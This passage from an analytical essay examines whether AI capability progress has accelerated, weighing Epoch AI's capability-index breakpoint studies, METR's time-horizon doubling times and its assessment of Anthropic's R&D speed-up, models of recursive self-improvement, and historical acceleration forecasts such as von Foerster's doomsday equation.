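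METR then plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for models that set a record. The slope of a straight line through these points gives the doubling time. The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that a model with this horizon can work alone for an hour.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Each additional point corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times longer. Larger yearly gains in the score should therefore go with shorter doubling times for the horizon.

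### A bend in April 2024

In its first study of the question, Epoch AI used the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted a line whose slope changes at one date, the breakpoint, and tried 5,000 dates to find the best one.

| | Best estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before the breakpoint, in points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
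| Gain after the breakpoint, in points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow the data. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two criteria that penalise each extra parameter, and both favoured the bend. On the stricter one, the evidence favoured the bend by a factor of 5.7, so someone who started out undecided should end up about 85 percent confident in it. That figure assumes that those two lines are the only options, and Epoch AI didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential.

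Epoch AI applied the same kind of analysis to METR's time horizons and found that growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

### METR's doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the task set and the first year included, with confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
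|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter as the start date gets later, as we would expect if growth had sped up. The longest series still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't run those models on the revised tasks.

The 89-day figure is the most striking and the least reliable. METR gives no interval for it, and its trend line starts just after a lull, which makes the line steeper. In that period, the horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version.

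The choice of tasks matters almost as much. Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

Bloggers have criticised how thin the data are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, where METR's data had only 14 tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. It concludes that the data show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. A commenter on the first post accepts that the measurements are noisy but thinks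 exponential progress is hard to dispute, though that is a weaker claim than acceleration.

METR has since found an error of its own. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Even if the newest model's horizon were cut by the full 20 percent and the others were unchanged, the doubling time since 2024 would rise only from 89 days to about 94.

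Errors in the human times could matter more. METR suggests that correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, and it can't rule out 60 percent. A 60 percent reduction would raise the doubling time to about 114 days, which is still much shorter than 196 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This hardly affects the evidence for a change in 2024, because the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was still under six hours. But it makes time horizons much less useful for checking whether the faster growth has continued.

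### Which curve predicts best

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a harder test, comparing how well eight curves predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics results, and an index based on WeirdML V2, the set of programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The eight curves represent three views of progress.

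| Pace of progress | Curves |
|---|---|
| Constant | One straight line |
| Changes once | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models; a line with at most one breakpoint |
| Keeps rising | A line with an added logarithmic term; quadratic; power law; exponential; hyperbola |

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

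To test the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data alone (for the ECI, scores up to June 2024) and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. It then added one more score, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit. With this method, called expanding-window cross-validation, a curve gains nothing by fitting random variation in past data.

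Epoch AI also ran the test on data prepared in other ways, and the overall conclusions stayed the same. One version included only record-setting models, for instance, and another included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Three of the measures showed acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best, with the reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several curves in which the pace rises steadily also did well, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in a single step.

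The separate lines also had an advantage because Epoch AI supplied the division into reasoning and non-reasoning models, and researchers knew how well reasoning models had done before anyone thought of dividing them this way. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that happened at about the same time. Companies used more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

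A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at problems of this kind. If so, the speed-up may be limited to the kinds of task that companies train for. But the series may instead be too short to show a change.

### Two lines and a lull

By September 2026, enough new models had come out for Epoch AI to look again. The best ECI score had risen along a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, based on a fit to 13 record-setting models. The line for non-reasoning models rose at 6 points a year, fitted to ten record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

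The figure of 6 points a year is an average over two years in which the pace changed a lot. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Non-reasoning models then gained 11 points over the next 12 months, which was already close to the pace of reasoning models.

Progress may have sped up in early 2024 for some reason other than reasoning models, the first of which came later. Or GPT-4 may have been an unusually large step forward that other companies took a year to match, in which case the slow year and the fast year roughly average out. The size of the lull after GPT-4 depends heavily on its exact score, which is estimated at 126 with a 90 percent interval of 121 to 130. If the true score was a few points lower than the estimate, much of the lull disappears.

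The first study put the breakpoint in April 2024, and its 90 percent interval ends on 19 August, before reasoning models were released. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the study required the two parts of the line to meet. These models arrived well above the old trend, and a line that can't jump has to start rising earlier to reach them. If we extend Epoch AI's two lines backwards, they cross in February 2024. We might therefore expect a breakpoint in April even if nothing had changed until September.

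### How often the method gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a known change of pace in simulated data. They simulated models and benchmarks, estimated capabilities from the scores, and fitted a line with one breakpoint. They counted an acceleration if the slope after the breakpoint exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

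The method also detected accelerations in simulations where the pace was constant. Its false-alarm rate averaged 38 percent and ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the period covered. At the average rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6, even if the method detects every real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

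On the real scores, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below the preset threshold of 2, so it did not flag an acceleration. Adding data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

The false-alarm rate is a good reason to doubt the first study, which also searched for the best breakpoint. It is a weaker reason to doubt the April 2026 test, which judged curves by their predictions. The 38 percent rate comes from invented data rather than a simulation of 2024, so the real risk of a false alarm could be higher or lower.

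Later data offer a simpler way to check whether the bend was a fluke. If it was, scores should have moved back towards the old pace of about 8 points a year, or about 4 points in six months. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record when the first study ended in December 2025. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a new record, the best score had risen by another 7.4 points.

### Narrow tests and shared flaws

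The three measures that sped up overlap more than they seem to. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of a US mathematics contest, and Ho and colleagues list all three among the benchmarks used for their capability scores. METR's tasks are separate but mostly involve software. Together, the mathematics index and METR's results therefore provide about one and a half independent confirmations of the ECI.

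Computers can automatically check most answers in mathematics and programming, which is often not possible in other work. This makes the two subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The ECI includes tests of common sense, video and writing, but Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

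A flaw that both measures share could make progress appear to speed up. For example, companies might have become better at training for tests. To look for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published results with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

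They also recalculated the average pace 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. It stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 percent of cases, compared with 0.55 for the full set. These checks support the overall trend, but they don't directly test whether the slope changed in 2024. The comparison of the two groups, for instance, uses only benchmarks from 2024 onwards and measures the level of the scores, not how fast they rose.

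Reasoning models also usually use more computing power per answer than earlier models did, and neither measure adjusts for cost. This doesn't matter for measuring what AI can do at any price, but the speed-up could be considerably smaller when measured by how much AI has improved for a fixed budget.

### Whether reasoning was a one-off gain

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) accept that recent gains were large but argue that they may soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models. Such a curve rises ever faster until its inflection point, then flattens towards a ceiling. METR had said the inflection point was far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025.

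Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by half an hour counts far more than being wrong by a factor of five about GPT-3, so the latest few models largely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

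We can also check the curve against later models, because a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizon in the data used to fit the curve was about 90 minutes in April 2025 and nearly 140 in August, so the curve probably passed 110 minutes at its inflection point in June and would level off at just under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in that data. METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, although the low end of the interval was 110 minutes. METR later estimated 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, about three times the ceiling.

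Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, with each following its own sigmoid. In this model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. The forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

Ge and colleagues also prove that the product of several successive sigmoids can look like exponential growth until the last one flattens. On this view, an apparently steady trend depends on new breakthroughs arriving in time. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives a similar forecast on different grounds, with growth slowing in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computation.

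The ECI gives some evidence against the second model. A sigmoid's percentage growth falls to half its initial rate by the inflection point, so its growth on a logarithmic scale slows well before then. If the index still tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, under that model it should have been flattening by the spring of 2026. Instead, the best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. A later plateau is still possible, but it wouldn't show that the pace failed to rise in 2024.

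### A jump, a steeper line or a rising slope

At least three things could have happened in 2024. Reasoning models could have raised scores once, after which progress continued at the old pace. The yearly gain could have risen to a new constant level. Or the yearly gain could have started to rise and kept rising. The third would support much more dramatic forecasts than the other two.

The table compares them using Epoch AI's trend lines from September 2026. The old line stood at 132.6 points on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the new one started at 137.3. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace.

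| What changed in September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 135.8 | 139.0 | 143.7 |
| A jump, then the old slope | 140.5 | 143.7 | 148.4 |
| A steeper slope, no jump | 139.6 | 146.8 | 157.3 |
| A slope that keeps rising, no jump | 137.3 | 145.0 | 162.0 |
| A jump and a steeper slope | 144.3 | 151.5 | 162.0 |
| Best actual score | 142.7 | 150.0 | 162.5 |

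After six months, a jump alone and a steeper slope alone gave nearly the same score, so nobody could have told them apart in early 2025. By June 2026 their scores differed by nine points. A jump alone gives a score 14 points below the best actual score, which rules it out on this measure unless the old slope was much steeper than Epoch AI's estimate.

The table sets the rising slope's rate of increase so that the line reaches 162 in June 2026, which makes its score for September 2025 five points too low. A jump combined with a steeper slope fits throughout, but the comparison unfairly favors it because Epoch AI fitted that line to the same scores.

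The pace may have jumped and then kept rising slightly. Fitting a quadratic curve to the 13 record scores since September 2024 gives a small upward bend, but the bend is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be noise. METR's data are even less useful for telling whether the pace is still rising. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a blog post on the statistics of time horizons, describes this limitation.

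The data therefore favour both a jump and a steeper slope. In June 2026 the new line was 18 points above where the old one would have been. The jump accounts for only about five of those points, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. How much steeper the slope became depends on which old pace we compare it with. The new pace of 14 points a year is more than twice the average of 6 for non-reasoning models and 1.7 times the 8 points a year in Epoch AI's first study, but only about a quarter faster than the 11 points that non-reasoning models gained in their last year.

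## Whether it rose again from late 2025

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again in late 2025. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers all companies, showed no such change up to June 2026. One company can speed up without the whole field doing so, and much of the dispute is about which models to count.

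### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes their list of the data they received, which includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

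The estimate of 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and is the ratio of yearly gains in index points after October 2025 to those before. If the ECI sped up by the same factor, its gain of 14 points a year would become about 27. The futurist Ramez Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. At the faster pace, that horizon would double every 2.3 months instead of every 4.3.

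METR's overall judgement draws on more than the index and is less precise. Most of the project's staff think the pace has about doubled, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. thezvi reports that the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The estimate could be too high because AECI measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on messier tasks may have sped up less. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20 percent higher than measured, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

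METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic without help from AI would be only 15 to 20 percent faster than before, depending on whether we multiply or add the effects of the different causes. Other causes probably played a large part at the start. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers.

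Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, and even the people who saw the redacted evidence found several plausible ways to read it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

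Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

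In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data don't show whether the speedup is above or below two. The baseline is also uncertain, because the fastest sustained rate may have been higher than the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

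### Which models to count

Anthropic's documents gave lower figures than METR did. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. The estimate reached 1.9 when METR added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

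If only released models are counted, scores may instead have jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise risen at the old rate. thezvi was always sceptical of this reading but concedes that it was valid before the newer data came out.

A single jump can easily look like a steeper slope. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and also jumps by 6 points halfway through one year. A trend line fitted only to models released at even intervals that year has a slope of 19 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace, even though the index rose at 10 points a year both before and after the jump.

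Later models can help distinguish between the two explanations. In this example, a line fitted to only the first nine months gives a factor of 2.1, and adding three more months at the old slope lowers it to 1.9. Anthropic's estimate instead rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when newer models were added. This is weak evidence against a single jump, because the 0.2 difference is small compared with the width of the interval.

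The dates of unreleased models also need care, because companies finish training a model some time before they release it. If a trend line uses release dates for older models and end-of-training dates for newer ones, it will bend upwards at the end even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. The estimate is sound only if it uses the same kind of date for both groups.

### One company or the whole frontier

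Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up but attributes much of the rise to its catching up. How much catching up can explain depends on the company's earlier pace. If Anthropic used to gain 14 points a year, like the frontier, a factor of 1.9 means it now gains about 27. If the frontier kept its old pace, catching up could explain the whole increase only if Anthropic started nearly 13 points behind, which is about 11 months of frontier progress. If Anthropic used to gain only 10 points a year, it now gains 19, and it would have had to start only 5 points behind.

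The ECI record passed from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's without rising any faster, which fits quite well with the idea that Anthropic was catching up. But Anthropic now leads, so it can no longer be catching up. If its new models keep gaining at 1.9 times the old rate, the frontier will speed up as soon as Anthropic releases them, whatever its competitors do.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Each company's growth rate stayed roughly constant, at three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. If Anthropic keeps growing tenfold while it makes up most of the total, the industry will be growing faster than before,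 but if its growth slows as it gets bigger, the acceleration will have been temporary.

### The case for a compounding speed-up

Cotra considers METR's findings the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI capability depends on effective compute. Its growth rate is that of training compute plus that of the algorithms' efficiency, and only the second has sped up. Let *s* be the share of the earlier growth that came from better algorithms. For total growth to double while training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

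*k* = (1 + *s*)/*s*.

If algorithms used to account for half the growth, *k* is 3, and if they accounted for two-thirds, it is 2.5. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. To speed up discovery by a factor of *k*, labour then has to rise by *k*², or between four and nine times. Because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner, labour would have to keep growing to hold the new pace, and she estimates that it must rise about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

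The required uplift depends heavily on the assumption of equal weight. If labour has weight *a* and experiments have weight 1 − *a*, the required uplift is *k*^(1/*a*).

| Weight of labour in discovery | Uplift needed if *k* = 2 | Uplift needed if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But according to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The range in the table is also so wide that agreement with a figure of 12 does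 little to test Cotra's estimate.

Another estimate comes from code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

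Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff, data and running its own agents. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its old trend implied, the labour uplift in Cotra's model would fall from 4–9 to 2–4.5.

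She next argues that the speed-up compounds, because better models help researchers work faster and so build even better models sooner. She says that naively extrapolating this gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

This could happen if the time needed for a given amount of progress kept halving. Suppose Anthropic now makes what used to be a year's worth of progress in six months. If the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, an unlimited amount of progress fits into 12 months. If each takes 90 percent as long as the one before, an unlimited amount fits into five years. If each takes six months, progress never becomes unlimited in a finite time. One measured doubling isn't enough to determine which of these ratios applies. The argument from shrinking gaps has the same weakness, because it also assumes that the halving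 continues.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Recursive self-improvement is a loose term for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, therefore analyses a narrower case, the condition for a runaway in which progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. METR's finding doesn't show whether that condition is met, because Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout.

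In the basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, so it can help more with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if

*d* + *u* × *v* > 1.

Here, making algorithms 1 percent more efficient directly raises the yearly improvement by *d* percent. It also raises AI's capability by *u* percent, and each percent of capability raises the yearly improvement by a further *v* percent. If *d* is 0.3, *u* is 0.5 and *v* is 1, algorithms that are 10 percent better raise the yearly improvement by 8 percent. But that improvement is added to algorithms that are already 10 percent better, so the percentage growth rate falls even though AI is helping to improve itself.

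Using real data, Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since the first coding agents came out. Because these gains compound, a 14-point rise in the ECI over a year would make research 3.3 times as productive at 9 percent per point, but 7.1 times as productive at 15 percent.

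The paper, which dates from September, before METR's assessment, reports that the return has been rising. If each point raises productivity by 15 percent, productivity doubles every five points. At 9 percent, it doubles every eight. Anthropic's staff report twice as much uplift from the newest internal model as from Mythos 5. If those two models are less than five points apart, the polls imply a self-sustaining loop, but that conclusion would depend on the answers that METR trusts least.

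Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger. His chart uses the same model as the paper, so their figures probably differ because they use different data. He relies heavily on OpenAI's records of its own research, while the paper's 9 percent comes from engineers' own reports of their productivity. People may well overestimate how much a tool helps them.

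Bottlenecks could also weaken a loop that is strong enough today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists shortages of computing power, data and the kinds of human judgement that AI lacks. METR found no serious bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### Benchmarks and real research tasks

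The sceptics' most direct evidence comes from inside OpenAI and Google. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its AI completed research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind then published a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI extended its series and revised its method. Naam used these figures to estimate 80 percent time horizons and compared them with the horizons that benchmark trends imply.

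| Company | 80 percent horizon on its own tasks | Ratio of benchmark estimate to this | Benchmark estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes, as adjusted by Naam | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |

Part of the gap arises because the two measures are based on different people's time. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

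Broken tasks can account for more of it. Researchers sometimes give an AI a task that is ambiguous or impossible, or the tools fail. If that happens with 15 percent of tasks, the AI has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. On METR's curve with *β* equal to 1, that cuts the measured horizon to a quarter. If a fifth of tasks are broken, no task is short enough for an 80 percent success rate. Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment for broken tasks at OpenAI, and he says the uncertainty about it hardly changes his conclusions.

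The gap nevertheless measures the level of ability rather than the pace of progress. If AI's time horizon is always 33 times shorter on real tasks than on benchmark tasks, both horizons double equally often, and the real-task horizon stays five doublings behind. At a doubling time of four months, that is a delay of 20 months.

Naam's other finding, which matters more for the pace, is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. If this holds up, the labs are getting better at benchmarks faster than at research, and METR's figure for well-specified tasks overstates the change in the work that matters most for the feedback loop. But four months is only long enough for about one doubling on the benchmark trend, and OpenAI changed its method between the two publications. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to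 check the finding. None of these data come from Anthropic, so they can't show that METR is wrong about Anthropic. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI does.

### What each view predicts for 2027

The rival explanations imply very different amounts of progress at Anthropic in the year to October 2027. The table shows how many years each amount would have taken at the pace before October 2025.

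| What has happened since October 2025 | Progress in the year to October 2027 |
|---|---|
| A single jump, or catching up that is now over | About 1 year's worth |
| A lasting change to a steeper slope | 1.9 years' worth |
| A pace that has risen evenly and keeps rising | 3.7 years' worth |
| A speed-up that compounds | More than that, with no clear limit |

The 1.9 is an average over the past year, so a pace that rose evenly from 1 would have reached 2.8 by October 2026.

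The people who expect compounding have made dated predictions. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. He projects that Claude will lead most of it by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect an explosion. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

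The difference should be clear on real research tasks. If OpenAI's 80 percent horizon doubled every four months from 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach about three hours by the end of 2027. If it doubled every 2.3 months, it would reach about 18 hours. If Naam is right about the recent slow growth, it will still be under three hours by then. An AI that reliably finishes only three-hour tasks could speed up research a great deal, but research at OpenAI would be hard to describe as nearly fully automated.

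The ECI should show sooner whether the pace rose again. Anthropic finished training its newest models between July and October 2026, and once it releases models of that strength, anyone can test them. If the frontier still gains about 14 points a year after that, the speed-up inside Anthropic was mostly due to catching up or an artifact of its own index. A gain of 25 points or more in a year would be very hard to explain in either of those ways.

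## How earlier trend claims fared

Forecasts that extend the latest speed-up into 2027 and beyond depend on premise 5, that what has sped up will keep speeding up. People have made similar claims for more than a century, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. The best-known claims that the pace would keep rising have fared much worse than claims that a trend would continue with the same doubling time.

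### Henry Adams and the square root

In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography *The Education of Henry Adams* (1907), the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by coal. He estimated that the useful power the world got from it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Despite the chapter's title, that is a constant growth rate, and it didn't last. Another century at that rate would have multiplied the power from coal about a thousandfold. World coal output in 2000 was only about six times that of 1900, and more efficient engines could not make up the difference.

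In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, written in 1909, Adams did claim that the pace would keep rising. He divided history into phases and assumed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years, until 1917, and the final phase about four, until 1921, when human thought would reach its limit. If the mechanical phase instead ran until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half, which puts the limit at 2025. Korotayev reports both limit dates, 1921 and 2025.

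Readers could have found the flaw in this rule before 1921, because its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905, before Adams wrote his essay. In centuries, the square root of 3 is about 1.7, so the phase would last until about 2073. A rule that makes each gap half the previous one avoids this problem, since half of a period is the same in any unit.

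### The population equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, made a much more careful claim about world population. In the usual models, growth per person either stays constant or falls as a population gets more crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per person. If growth per person is proportional to the population *N*, then

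d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*,

where *C* is a constant. Dividing by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at some finite date *t*₀. The solution is *N* = *C*/(*t*₀ − *t*), a hyperbola that goes to infinity at that date. They allowed for a slightly different exponent and fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

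The typical error was 7 percent, and the final date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. In this equation, the population's doubling time keeps shrinking because it is always about half the time left until late 2026. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) wrongly calls the model exponential.

The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the choice of 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. TIME reported then that he didn't really expect an infinite population. His forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before, and von Foerster's paper called for cutting the birth rate by about half.

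The table compares the equation with the real population, in billions.

| Middle of the year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The equation predicted world population well for more than 30 years, and if anything its figures were too low. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran follow-ups called "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, both listed on Umpleby's website. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the equation at the halfway point in 1994, while IBTimes UK says it began to fall behind around 1993. The predicted and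 actual populations were so close by then that the exact year depends on whose population figures one uses.

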